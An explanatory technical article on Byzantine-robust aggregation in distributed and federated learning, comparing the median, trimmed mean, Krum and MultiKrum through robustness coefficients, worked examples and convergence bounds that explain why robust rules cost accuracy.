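# Why Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Costs Accuracy in Distributed Learning

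## Distributed training, Byzantine workers and robust averaging

Byzantine-robust aggregation is a family of methods for training one machine-learning model on many machines when some of them may send false results. In ordinary distributed training, a central server averages the messages from the other machines, called workers. A single bad worker can ruin that average, so a robust method replaces the average with a statistic that is less sensitive to bad messages, usually one related to the median. This keeps training from collapsing, but the finished model is usually less accurate than if the server had averaged only the honest workers' messages, and the gap can remain however long training continues. Most of the theory attributes the gap to the distance between the robust method's output and the average of the honest messages.

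### One round of training

A model's behaviour depends on numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a single number that grows with the model's mistakes on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters therefore lowers the loss. This multiple is called the learning rate. Training is slow if the learning rate is too small, and each step overshoots if it is too large.

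Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, set out the distributed version in its standard form. The server sends the current parameters to all n workers. Each honest worker computes the gradient of the loss on its own data and sends it back. The server combines the n gradients into one and takes a step:

θ_new = θ_old − γ · F(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ)

Here θ is the list of parameters, γ is the learning rate, gᵢ is the message from worker i, and F is the aggregation rule. In ordinary training, F is the plain average. The first robust methods changed only F.

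The workers may be processors in one data centre or phones. In federated learning, which Google tried out on its phone keyboard, the data stays on its owner's device and the server receives only the workers' messages. A worker can send raw gradients, or it can take many steps by itself and then send the total change in its parameters, which greatly reduces communication.

### Byzantine workers

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which imagines generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. The traitors stand for computer components that malfunction and give conflicting information to different parts of a system. The paper proves that, with spoken messages, the loyal generals can reach agreement only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total. Distributed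 training can tolerate a larger share of Byzantine workers because a reliable server hears from every worker directly. An honest majority is enough for some guarantee, but no guarantee is possible once half the workers are Byzantine.

A Byzantine worker is one that may send anything, and it need not be hostile. Hardware sometimes produces a wrong result without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) cites Meta's count of six unplanned interruptions from this cause in 54 days of training a language model. The size of such an error does not reliably predict the damage it causes. In the fault experiments of *TrainSDC* (2026), some large deviations faded as training went on, while other errors biased later updates and did lasting harm.

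Hostile workers become a practical worry once strangers can join. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of text) over the internet, with unvetted participants. A validator tested whether participants' updates lowered the loss on small batches of data and chose which updates to include. The system then rescaled the updates relative to their median size so that no single one could dominate. This kind of scoring requires the validator to have clean data, which is often unavailable, as Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*. The theory of robust aggregation mostly concerns a server that sees only the workers' messages.

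That theory gives the attacker nearly every advantage. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) assumes that Byzantine workers can collude and have access to all the data, the server's program and even the random numbers the server draws. The server therefore can't defend itself by averaging a random subset of the messages, because the attacker would know in advance which subset it will pick. The attacker can also control different machines in different rounds. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) instead keeps the set of Byzantine workers fixed, because a server can learn nothing from a worker's past if bad workers can trade places with good ones.

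The number of Byzantine workers is f. The server's operator does not know which workers are Byzantine and may not know f exactly, so the operator picks a number f̂ for the aggregation rule to tolerate, perhaps based on past failure statistics.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that one Byzantine worker can make the plain average of all workers' messages equal to any vector the attacker chooses. The attacker multiplies the chosen vector by n, the number of workers, subtracts the sum of everyone else's messages, and sends the result. Fixed unequal weights do not help, since the attacker can adjust the calculation to account for them. Older remedies from distributed computing do not carry over well either. Having every machine repeat the same heavy computation defeats the purpose of sharing the work, and having the machines vote on an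 update gives them no way to check that its sender computed it from real data.

So the server needs an aggregation rule whose output f arbitrary messages can shift only by a bounded amount. Statisticians had studied such rules since the 1960s, when Tukey and Huber founded robust statistics with their work on contaminated data (*Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination*, 2026). Blanchard and colleagues brought the idea to distributed training in 2017 with Krum, which selects a message that lies close to its neighbours. Within months, Chen and colleagues proposed a version of the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the messages. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each parameter separately, and the trimmed mean, which drops the extreme values before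 averaging. Soon after, RSA instead used a penalty to limit each worker's influence on the model.

The origins of robust aggregation in statistics may help explain why accuracy suffered. Karimireddy and colleagues observe that classical robust statistics sought only estimators that stay bounded when a large share of the data is bad. Training a model requires more than a bounded estimate. Yin and colleagues illustrate this with a server that outputs zero whatever the workers send, which no attacker can influence but which also learns nothing.

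The usual target is the honest loss, the average loss over the honest workers' data. Byzantine workers' data is excluded because it may be fake or may not exist. With no Byzantine workers, the honest loss is the ordinary training loss. The natural benchmark for a robust rule is a server that knows which workers are honest and averages only their updates. For large neural networks, even that server might not find the lowest possible loss. Theorems therefore often guarantee only a point where the gradient of the honest loss is close to zero, so that no small step would reduce the loss much.

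This measure captures the harm from attacks meant to make the model worse overall. It reveals little about backdoors, in which an attacker leaves general accuracy intact but plants a hidden misbehaviour that appears on particular inputs. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, set backdoors aside as a separate open problem. The accuracy losses discussed here come from attacks on overall accuracy or from the defences themselves.

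### Why honest workers disagree

If all honest workers sent exactly the same vector, the server could recover the honest average with no error by taking the vector that most workers sent, because honest workers are in the majority. In practice, honest workers send different vectors, for two reasons.

Workers hold different data, which is called heterogeneity. For example, one phone's owner writes in Portuguese and another's in Polish, and photographs of animals differ between countries. Even if each worker computed its gradient from all its examples, the gradients would point in different directions, because a somewhat different model fits each worker's data best.

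The other reason is gradient noise. Processing a whole dataset every round takes too much computation, so a worker usually estimates its gradient from a small random batch of examples. The estimate depends on which examples are drawn, so even two workers with identical data would get different estimates. Averaging over a larger batch divides the typical deviation by the square root of the batch size, so four times as many examples halve it. Larger batches don't reduce heterogeneity, because the workers' underlying gradients differ no matter how precisely each is estimated.

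Attackers can hide behind both differences in workers' data and noise in their gradients. When data differ, Byzantine workers can all copy one honest worker's messages, which gives that worker's data too much weight. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed this attack in the bucketing paper and noted that no filter can remove the copies, because each is identical to an honest message. When gradients are noisy, a Byzantine worker can send a message that is slightly shifted from the honest ones but within their normal scatter. One such shift has little effect, but shifts in the same direction add up over thousands of rounds, and an aggregation rule that processes each round independently has no record of the pattern.

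### Ten workers, one number each

A model with a single parameter is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose ten workers each send the server one number. Eight are honest, and of these, five send 0 and three send 1, so the honest average is 3/8. The other two are Byzantine. The server can use either the mean or the median of the ten numbers.

| The two Byzantine workers send | Mean | Distance from 0.375 | Median | Distance from 0.375 |
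|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 each | 200.3 | 199.925 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0 each | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.375 |

Under the crude attack, the mean rises to 200.3, while the median is 0.5, halfway between the fifth and sixth numbers in order. The median would be the same if the attackers sent a million. Under the quiet attack, the mean is more accurate than the median, which falls to 0, three times as far from the honest average as it was under the crude attack.

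The aggregation error is the squared distance between a rule's output and the average of the honest messages. For the median, it is about 0.016 under the crude attack and 0.141 under the quiet one, about nine times as much. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a robust rule keeps this error within a bound that depends on how much the honest workers differ and what share of all workers is Byzantine.

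The median of the eight honest numbers is already 0, so the attackers are not responsible for the whole 0.141. The two false zeros kept the median at 0, while the two 1000s happened to move it closer to the honest average. But the quiet attack prevents the server from correcting the error. A server that receives two 1000s among zeros and ones can discard them and recover 0.375 exactly, whereas one that receives seven zeros and three ones can't tell which are false. If two of the zeros are false, the honest average is 0.375; if two of the ones are false, it is 0.125. The messages are identical in both cases, so whatever number the server chooses will be off by at least 0.125 in one of them. Yin and colleagues warn that in full-sized training, too, false messages of moderate size are hard to detect and can reduce accuracy considerably even when few workers send them.

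Later rounds may not cancel an error made in one round. Suppose the ten numbers are the workers' data, with the two attackers posing as workers whose number is 0, and the model fits a single parameter, θ, to the data. A worker with number a has loss ½(θ − a)², whose gradient is θ − a. The honest loss is lowest at θ = 0.375, but the median of the ten gradients is θ − 0 = θ, so every step pulls the parameter towards 0. If θ starts at 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, each round reduces θ by a tenth. After nine rounds θ is about 0.387, close to the honest optimum, but after ten it is 0.349, and it keeps falling.

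The error floor is the part of the final error that remains however long training runs. Here the parameter ends up 0.375 away from its best value, and the honest loss settles at 0.1875 when it could have been about 0.117. A smaller learning rate would only slow the parameter's convergence to 0.

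## How far each aggregation rule can land from the honest average

In the ten-worker example, the median's aggregation error was 0.141 under the quiet attack. The size of that error should be judged against how much the honest workers disagreed. Their eight numbers had a variance (the average squared distance from their own mean) of 0.234, so the error was 0.6 times the variance. Multiplying every message by ten would multiply both the error and the variance by a hundred, so the ratio would not change. The ratio therefore measures how well a rule did in one round, regardless of the scale of the messages, and its largest possible value measures how badly the rule can do.

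### The five rules as procedures

Suppose the server receives n messages, each a vector with one entry per parameter, and the operator has correctly guessed the number of Byzantine workers, so f̂ = f.

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the n workers' values for each parameter and keeps the middle one, or the average of the middle two if n is even. The resulting vector usually matches no worker's message. The error arises because the median depends on the order of the values but ignores the distances between them. If nine workers send 0 and eight send 1, the median is 0. If the eight send 1,000 instead, the median is still 0, but the average rises from 0.47 to 470.6. So an honest minority whose data imply a large change in some parameter has no more influence than one whose data imply a small change.

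The geometric median treats each vector as a single point and finds the location with the smallest total distance to all of them. No formula gives this location directly, so servers approximate it with the Weiszfeld algorithm, which repeatedly replaces a guess with a weighted average of the messages, giving closer messages larger weights. Each pass takes work proportional to n, as Karimireddy and colleagues note in the bucketing paper. With a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median. It has the same weakness in higher dimensions, where every message still pulls on the result with equal force, however far away it is.

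That equal pull also means that an obvious outlier always keeps some influence. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with the Huber estimator, which treats nearby messages as the mean does and distant ones as the geometric median does. In the test, ten honest points were scattered around (0, 0) and nine false ones were tightly clustered around (10, 10). Even when the computation started at the exact honest average, the estimate drifted away and settled at a biased point.

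The coordinate-wise trimmed mean again handles each parameter separately. The server sorts the n values, drops the f largest and the f smallest, and averages the rest. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) gives the formula, in which v₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value:

TM(v₁, …, vₙ) = (v₍f+1₎ + … + v₍n−f₎) / (n − 2f)

With 17 workers and f = 4, trimming keeps nine values for each parameter, which preserves much of the benefit of averaging. But the server always drops 2f values, and at most f of them can be false, so it drops at least f honest values. If four attackers send enormous positive numbers, trimming removes all four, along with the four smallest honest values. The result is the average of the nine largest honest values, which is higher than the honest average unless the honest workers agree.

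Krum works with distances between messages. For each message, the server computes the squared distance to every other message and adds up the n − f − 2 smallest of these distances. The sum is the message's score, and the server outputs the message with the lowest score, unchanged. Comparing every pair of messages takes work proportional to n². (The theorems below use a slight variant that counts the n − f nearest messages, including the message itself.)

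Krum returns a single worker's message, which contains all of that worker's gradient noise, whereas averaging thirteen honest messages would cancel much of the noise. If a server picked an honest worker at random, the expected squared distance between that worker's message and the honest average would be exactly the variance, so the ratio would be 1 on average. Krum does better than this if some message lies near the centre. In a model with many parameters, however, independent noise tends to leave all the messages about equally far from their average, so there is no central message to pick.

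MultiKrum computes the same scores as Krum but averages the m lowest-scoring messages. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) points out that m = 1 gives Krum and m = n gives the plain average. It uses m = n − f − 2, while the strongest guarantee so far is for m = n − f. Averaging many messages cancels the noise left when Krum selects just one. The remaining error comes from the choice of messages, because a false message close to most of the others can score lower than an honest message further out and replace it. This shifts the average both by removing the honest message and by adding the false one.

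### The robustness coefficient

Allouah and colleagues turned the ratio of error to variance into a general criterion. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors x₁, …, xₙ and any set S containing n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²

Here S represents the set of honest workers' messages, |S| is the number of vectors in it, and x̄_S is their average. The server can't identify the honest messages, so the inequality has to hold for every set S of n − f messages. The left side is the aggregation error, and the right side is the variance of the honest messages multiplied by the robustness coefficient κ. The definition makes no assumption about how the honest messages are distributed or what the attackers want. If f is at least 1, the plain average doesn't satisfy the definition for any κ, because one attacker can move the average anywhere.

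The coefficient matters for the finished model because the error floor in the convergence theorems is proportional to κ.

The definition does not give each rule a single number, however. A rule that is (f, 3)-robust is also (f, 300)-robust, so a large published κ may reflect a bad rule or merely a crude proof. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, removed the ambiguity by defining κ* as the smallest coefficient that works:

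κ*(F) = the supremum, over all x₁, …, xₙ and all S, of ‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² / [(1/|S|) · Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²]

This is the ratio for the worst possible input. (The supremum is the largest value the ratio reaches, or the value it approaches without reaching.) Finding κ* usually means bounding it from above and below. The ratio for any particular set of messages is a lower bound. An upper bound must hold for every possible input, which is much harder to prove, and for several rules the two bounds are still far apart.

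### A minimum for every rule

No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f). Allouah and colleagues prove this with one set of messages that has two possible explanations.

Let n − f workers send 0 and f workers send 1. Suppose first that the workers who sent 0 are the honest ones. Their variance is zero, so a rule with a finite coefficient must output their common value, 0.

Now suppose instead that all f workers who sent 1 are honest and that the f Byzantine workers are among those who sent 0. The honest workers are then f ones and n − 2f zeros, with an average of f/(n − f). The server has received exactly the same messages as before, so it outputs 0 again. Its squared error is f²/(n − f)², the variance of the honest messages is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)², and dividing one by the other gives

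κ ≥ f / (n − 2f)

With 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, the server receives thirteen zeros and four ones. Under the second explanation, all four ones are honest, so the honest average is 4/13, or about 0.31. An output of 0 then has a squared error of 0.095. The honest workers' variance is 0.213, so the ratio of squared error to variance is 4/9. The square root of that ratio is 2/3, which means the output misses the honest average by two-thirds of the honest workers' root-mean-square distance from it.

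The bound rises slowly at first and then steeply. With 17 workers, it is 0.07 for one attacker, 0.44 for four, 1.2 for six and 8 for eight. At the breakdown point, where half the workers are Byzantine, the two explanations require the outputs 0 and 1 from the same messages, so no rule can have a finite coefficient.

### Two bad inputs for seventeen workers

Most of the rules can do worse than the universal minimum, and each has its own weakness. Bareilles and colleagues use two sets of messages that expose these weaknesses, here with n = 17 and f = 4.

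In the first case, eight honest workers send 1, five honest workers send 0, and the four attackers also send 0. The honest average is 8/13, or about 0.62, but with the attackers included, zeros outnumber ones nine to eight, so both medians return 0. Krum also returns 0, because the thirteen messages nearest to a 0 (counting itself) are nine zeros and four ones, for a total squared distance of 4, while the thirteen nearest to a 1 are eight ones and five zeros, for a total of 5.

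In the second case, four honest workers send −1, nine send 0, and the four attackers send a number just below 1. The honest average is −4/13, or about −0.31. The zeros have the best scores, and the false messages come next because they are slightly closer to the zeros than the honest −1s are. MultiKrum with m = 13 therefore averages the nine zeros with the four false messages and gets about +0.31, roughly the honest average with the opposite sign.

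For each case, the table gives the aggregation error divided by the variance of the honest messages. In the second column, the attackers' number is arbitrarily close to 1.

| Rule | Honest: eight 1s, five 0s. False: four 0s | Honest: four −1s, nine 0s. False: four just below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| MultiKrum, m = 13 | 0.40 | 1.78 |
| Krum | 1.60 | 0.44 |
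| Either median | 1.60 | 0.44 |

In both cases, the plain average is at least as accurate as every robust rule because these attackers send messages within or close to the normal range of the honest ones. Similarly, the plain average beat the median under the quiet attack on ten workers.

Neither input is typical, though, because the attackers choose only their own four messages and need the honest workers' messages to fall into two clumps of the right sizes. Two rules with the same worst case can behave very differently on ordinary inputs. If seventeen honest messages follow a bell curve around a common centre, the coordinate-wise median's error is only about 0.03 times the variance. Krum's is close to 1 times the variance in a model with many parameters, because Krum outputs a single message with all its noise.

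### What the theorems guarantee

An upper bound requires a proof that no case is worse. Allouah and colleagues proved upper bounds for the trimmed mean, both medians and Krum in 2023. Bareilles and colleagues improved the Krum bound and added one for MultiKrum. For n = 17 and f = 4, the published upper bounds and the lower bounds from the examples above are as follows.

| Rule | κ* is at least | κ* is at most | Formula for the upper bound |
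|---|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.44 | – | – |
| Trimmed mean | 0.44 | 3.85 | 6 · f/(n−2f) · (1 + f/(n−2f)) |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.60 | 8.35 | 4 · (1 + f/(n−2f))² |
| Geometric median | 1.60 | 8.35 | 4 · (1 + f/(n−2f))² |
| Krum | 1.60 | 8.42 | (√2 + 1)² · (n−f)/(n−2f) |
| MultiKrum, m = n − f | 1.78 | 5.35 | (n−f)/(n−2f) · (√((n−2f)/(n−f)) + √(2f/(n−f)) + f/(n−f))² |

Here n − f is 13 and n − 2f is 9, so f/(n − 2f) is 0.444, and both 1 + f/(n − 2f) and (n − f)/(n − 2f) are 1.444. The trimmed mean's bound is 6 × 0.444 × 1.444 = 3.85, the medians' is 4 × 1.444² = 8.35, and Krum's is 5.828 × 1.444 = 8.42. For MultiKrum, the bracket is 0.832 + 0.784 + 0.308 = 1.924, so the bound is 1.444 × 1.924² = 5.35.

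Krum outputs a single message, and its proof bounds how far that message can be from the honest average. Krum scores each message by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f nearest messages. An honest message's score can't exceed the sum of its squared distances to the n − f honest messages, and averaged over the honest workers, that sum is 2(n − f) times the variance. Krum selects the message with the lowest score, so the selected message's score is no higher than this average. An attacker's message can therefore be selected only if it is close to n − f messages, at least n − 2f of which must be honest. The selected message is near a group of honest messages, and that group is near the honest average, so adding the two distances bounds the error. The factor (n − f)/(n − 2f) enters the bound because the group may include only some of the honest workers. As f approaches half of n, the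 group shrinks and the guarantee weakens.

For the geometric median, the argument compares two candidate locations. Suppose the geometric median lies a distance D from the honest average. Moving from the honest average to the median brings the server closer to each of the f false messages by at most D. It also takes the server further from each honest message, by at least D minus twice that message's own distance from the average. The median has the smallest total distance, so the savings must be at least as large as the costs:

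f · D ≥ (n − f) · D − 2 · (sum of the honest messages' distances from their average)

Rearranging shows that, for 17 workers and 4 attackers, D is at most 2.89 times the average honest distance. Squaring 2.89 gives the coefficient 8.35. The coordinate-wise median has the same bound because it is the geometric median of each parameter taken separately. Squared errors and variances both add across parameters, so a coefficient that holds for each parameter also holds for the whole vector.

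### Exact values for the coordinate-wise rules

Bareilles and colleagues leave open the exact coefficients of the trimmed mean and the two medians. A short argument gives them for the two coordinate-wise rules.

It rests on a fact about averages. Take h numbers with average A and variance V, and choose any k of them (k < h), with average a. Then

(a − A)² ≤ V · (h − k)/k

This holds because replacing each of the k chosen numbers with their average, and each of the remaining numbers with theirs, cannot increase the variance. The variance after the replacement is (a − A)² · k/(h − k).

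For one parameter, raising a false value can never lower the trimmed mean, so the attackers do the most damage by putting all their values above every honest value or all of them below. If they go above, the trimmed mean is the average of the nine largest of the thirteen honest values. With h = 13 and k = 9, the squared error is at most 4/9 of the variance, so the published bound of 3.85 is almost nine times too high. In general, the squared error is at most f/(n − 2f) times the variance, and by this measure no robust rule can do better.

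The median of 17 values is the ninth smallest. If the four attackers send values below everyone else's, it becomes the fifth smallest of the thirteen honest values. If this value lies a distance t below the honest average, then five honest values are at least t below that average, and the inequality with k = 5 gives t² ≤ V · 8/5. (If it lies t above the average, the nine largest honest values are at least t above the average, and t² ≤ V · 4/9.) The exact coefficient of the coordinate-wise median is therefore 1.6, or (n − 1)/(n − 2f + 1) for any odd n.

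With one attacker among 17 workers, the trimmed mean's coefficient is 0.07 and the median's is 1, fifteen times as large. With four attackers, the median's is 3.6 times as large. With eight, both coefficients are 8, because dropping eight values from each end leaves only the median. Trimming therefore has its largest relative advantage when attackers are rare, provided the operator knows how rare they are, because a server that trims for four attackers when only one exists discards honest values unnecessarily.

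The argument doesn't extend to the geometric median, which does not treat parameters separately. Its coefficient is still known only to lie between 1.6 and 8.35.

### What the 2026 paper corrected

Allouah and colleagues described their 2023 analysis as tight, which their appendix explains as meaning that the coefficients have the best possible order of magnitude, provided n exceeds 2f by at least a fixed proportion of f. The trimmed mean's coefficient shrinks in proportion to f/n as attackers become rarer, while those of the medians and Krum can't fall below a constant. The 2023 proof improved on an earlier analysis, which had given the coordinate-wise median a coefficient that grew with the number of workers or parameters. The difference between the trimmed mean and the other rules motivated nearest neighbor mixing, a preliminary averaging step that reduces the coefficients of the medians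 and Krum to order f/n.

However, an order of magnitude is too coarse for choosing between rules at a given n and f, and Bareilles and colleagues object that the bounds are larger than they need to be. Krum's upper bound was 6(n − f)/(n − 2f), which is 8.67 for 17 workers and 4 attackers. They lowered it to 8.42 by improving one step of the proof, which splits the error into two parts. The 2023 proof weighted both parts equally, which gave the constant 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 6. Choosing the best weights reduces that constant to 3 + 2√2, or about 5.83.

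They made more progress on the lower bound. Their comparison table lists the universal 0.44 as the earlier lower bound for Krum, which understates the 2023 result. Allouah and colleagues also had an example specific to Krum and the medians, which gives 0.86 for these numbers of workers. The new example raises this to 1.6. Krum's true coefficient could still be anywhere from 1.6 to 8.42, so it might equal the coordinate-wise median's or be five times as large.

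MultiKrum had no such guarantee. Blanchard and colleagues suggested it in 2017 as an extension of Krum but did not analyse it. Practitioners still came to prefer it, and in the experiments that Bareilles and colleagues cite, including some in the original Krum paper, it was more robust and faster to train. Bareilles and colleagues gave the first proof that it is robust. The inequality in their theorem is printed the wrong way round, which makes the formula look like a lower bound on κ*, but the surrounding text and the proof make clear that it is an upper bound.

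The theorem also covers other values of m, the number of messages averaged. Averaging only a few messages brings no provable benefit. For 17 workers and 4 attackers, the bound stays at Krum's 8.42 until m reaches 9, then falls to 6.50 at m = 11 (n − f − 2) and 5.35 at m = 13. When attackers are a tiny share of a large group, the bound starts to improve once m exceeds about 17% of n.

That helps to explain the practitioners' preference, but the theorems don't prove that MultiKrum has a smaller worst case than Krum. Its upper bound is lower, but the two intervals overlap. With 17 workers and 4 attackers, the theorems do prove that MultiKrum's worst case is larger than the coordinate-wise median's, since it is at least 1.78 and the median's is exactly 1.6. MultiKrum's upper bound must also be somewhat loose when attackers are rare. It tends to 1 as their share goes to zero, but with no attackers,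 MultiKrum with m = n − f is the plain average and has no error.

A comparison table that Wang and colleagues published in July 2026 still gives the older 2023 coefficients for Krum, the medians and the trimmed mean. These remain valid as upper bounds, but they don't support a ranking of the rules. Krum's coefficient is 8.67 and the medians' is 8.35, and neither the difference nor the order is meaningful.

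### Other ways to measure the error

Some papers bound the error using the largest distance between an honest message and the honest average, instead of the variance. *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (Li, Xiao and Skoglund, 2025) requires the squared error to be at most a constant times the square of that distance. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (2023) derives constants of this kind for seven rules.

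This standard is easier to meet. Suppose that of thirteen honest workers, twelve send 0 and one sends 1. The variance is 0.071, but the largest squared deviation is 0.852, so the same constant allows twelve times the error. Because an average can't exceed the largest value in it, any valid κ also works as a constant under the new definition. Converting a constant from the new definition back to κ can multiply it by the number of honest workers.

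The published constants again reflect the proofs as much as the rules. For 17 workers and 4 attackers, the table in Li and colleagues gives 1.28 for the trimmed mean, 8.35 for the geometric median, 9.70 for Krum and, in any model with at least 52 parameters, 44.5 for the coordinate-wise median. The true constant for the coordinate-wise median is at most 1.6, because its coefficient of 1.6 carries over to this definition. The table therefore doesn't show that it is far worse than the geometric median.

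*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) also uses the largest deviation but does not square the distances. It proves that no rule can have a constant below the smaller of f/(n − 2f) and 1. For 17 workers and 4 attackers, this bound is 0.44, which the example of thirteen zeros and four ones also proves. κ has the same universal minimum, but the two numbers are not comparable. If both the error and the largest deviation are squared, the paper's bound is squared too, giving 0.20.

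The result can also depend on the size of the model if the definition doesn't square the distances. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) uses unsquared distances and obtains a coefficient for the coordinate-wise median of 2√d · (1 + f/(n − 2f)), where d is the number of parameters. With a million parameters, 17 workers and 4 attackers, that is about 2,889, against 2.89 for the geometric median. The factor √d appears because unsquared lengths, unlike squared ones, don't add up across parameters. With so few workers, 2,889 greatly overstates the possible error. A κ* of 1.6 limits the error to 1.26 times the root-mean-square distance of the honest messages from their average, and for the 13 honest messages here, that distance is at most √13 times the ordinary average distance. The coefficient therefore can't exceed 4.6, however many parameters the model has.

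## Convergence theorems: how the error of each step becomes a floor

The robustness coefficient bounds the aggregation error in a single round, but training takes thousands of rounds. Errors in random directions would largely cancel over that many steps and barely harm the final model, but attackers have no reason to let them cancel. The convergence theorems therefore allow for an error in the worst direction every round. Most of them extend one short calculation.

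### One step of gradient descent

The calculation assumes that the honest loss is L-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance the parameters move. This limits how sharply the loss can curve upwards, so for any step

loss(θ_new) ≤ loss(θ_old) + g · (θ_new − θ_old) + (L/2) · ‖θ_new − θ_old‖²

Here g is the gradient of the honest loss at θ_old. Suppose the honest workers compute their gradients from all their data, so that their average is exactly g. A robust rule outputs g + e, and the squared length of e is the aggregation error. With a learning rate of 1/L, the parameters move by −(g + e)/L. Substituting this into the inequality gives

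loss(θ_new) ≤ loss(θ_old) − ‖g‖²/(2L) + ‖e‖²/(2L)

The terms containing the product of the gradient g and the aggregation error e cancel, so each round lowers the loss by at least ‖g‖²/(2L) − ‖e‖²/(2L). The loss must therefore fall as long as ‖g‖ is larger than ‖e‖. Once ‖g‖ falls to ‖e‖, training may stall.

Adding up the inequalities for T rounds cancels all the intermediate losses and leaves

average of ‖g‖² ≤ 2L · (initial loss − lowest loss)/T + average of ‖e‖²

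The term containing T vanishes as training continues because the total decrease in loss is bounded. The average of ‖e‖², the squared aggregation error, does not shrink because each round adds a new error. If the variance of the honest workers' gradients is at most G², a rule with coefficient κ keeps ‖e‖² at or below κG² in every round. The bound on the average squared gradient therefore levels off at κG².

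A smaller learning rate γ does not lower this floor. To first order, a step changes the loss by −γ(‖g‖² + g · e), so reducing γ shrinks the progress and the damage from the error e in the same proportion. By contrast, ordinary gradient noise in an honest average has mean zero, so it drops out of the expected first-order change and leaves only a term proportional to γ², which a small learning rate makes negligible.

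The bound covers the average over all rounds, and the server can't identify the best round because it doesn't have access to the honest gradient. In the paper that introduced κ, Allouah and colleagues have the server return the model for which the aggregation rule's output had the smallest norm. They guarantee that the squared gradient norm at that model is at most 4κG² plus a term that shrinks as 1/T.

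### The ten workers, trained to the end

In the ten-worker example, the median moved the model to 0 instead of the honest optimum of 0.375. Each worker's gradient was θ minus its own number, so L and the theorem's learning rate are both 1.

Suppose θ starts at 1. The median of the ten gradients is 1 and the honest average is 0.625, so e is 0.375. The inequality gives a fall in the loss of (0.625² − 0.375²)/2 = 0.125, which is exactly how much the loss falls as the model moves to 0. There the honest average is −0.375 and the median is 0, so g and e have the same length and the model stays at 0.

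Any other learning rate below 2 leads to the same point, where the honest loss is 0.070 above its minimum. The server has no sign of the error, because the rule outputs exactly zero, as it would at a true optimum.

The published formula for the median gives κ = 7.11 for ten workers and two attackers. The honest variance G² is 0.234, so κG² is 1.67, while the true squared gradient is 0.14. The exact κ is only 1. If both attackers send low values, the median is the average of the third and fourth smallest honest values, which is at least the average of the four smallest. The inequality for subsets, with four of eight numbers chosen, then limits the squared error to 4/4 = 1 times the variance. High values give the same limit by symmetry, and attackers on opposite sides cause less error.

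| | Squared gradient | Excess loss | Where θ can end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound with the published κ of 7.11 | 1.67 | 0.83 | −0.92 to 1.67 |
| Bound with the exact κ of 1 | 0.23 | 0.12 | −0.11 to 0.86 |
| What happens | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0 |

The published bound is correct but useless here. The range it gives for θ includes every number any worker holds, and its limit on the excess loss is more than four times the initial excess loss of 0.195.

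The whole twelvefold gap comes from κG². The descent calculation adds no slack, because the squared gradient at θ = 0 equals the aggregation error. A factor of 7.1 arises because the published coefficient is that much larger than the exact one. The remaining factor of 1.7 arises because five zeros and three ones are not the worst possible data. If four honest workers held 0 and four held 1, the same attack would again bring the model to 0, but the squared gradient and G² would both be 0.25, so the bound with the exact coefficient would hold with equality.

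### When disagreement grows with the gradient

In that example the honest gradients always differ by the same amounts, so one number G² describes their disagreement everywhere. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) give a simple case where no such number exists. Two honest workers, each with one data point, fit a line of slope θ through the origin by least squares. One worker's gradient is θ and the other's is always 0. The variance of the two gradients is θ²/4, which grows without limit as θ moves away from 0.

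They therefore let the variance grow with the average gradient:

variance of the honest gradients ≤ G² + B² · ‖g‖²

The two workers satisfy this with G = 0 and B = 1. Putting the new limit into the descent calculation adds κB²‖g‖² to the aggregation error. Moving that term to the left side and dividing by 1 − κB² gives their theorem:

average of ‖g‖² ≤ κG²/(1 − κB²) + 2L · (initial loss − lowest loss)/((1 − κB²) · T)

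The theorem requires κB² to be less than 1, since otherwise the error could be as large as the gradient and cancel it. Below that limit, a larger B raises the floor and slows training. For 17 workers with 4 attackers, the trimmed mean's exact coefficient of 0.44 allows B² up to but not including 2.25, whereas the published coefficient of 3.85 requires B² to be below 0.26. With the exact coefficient, the floor is 0.80 · G² when B² = 1, compared with 0.44 · G² when B = 0.

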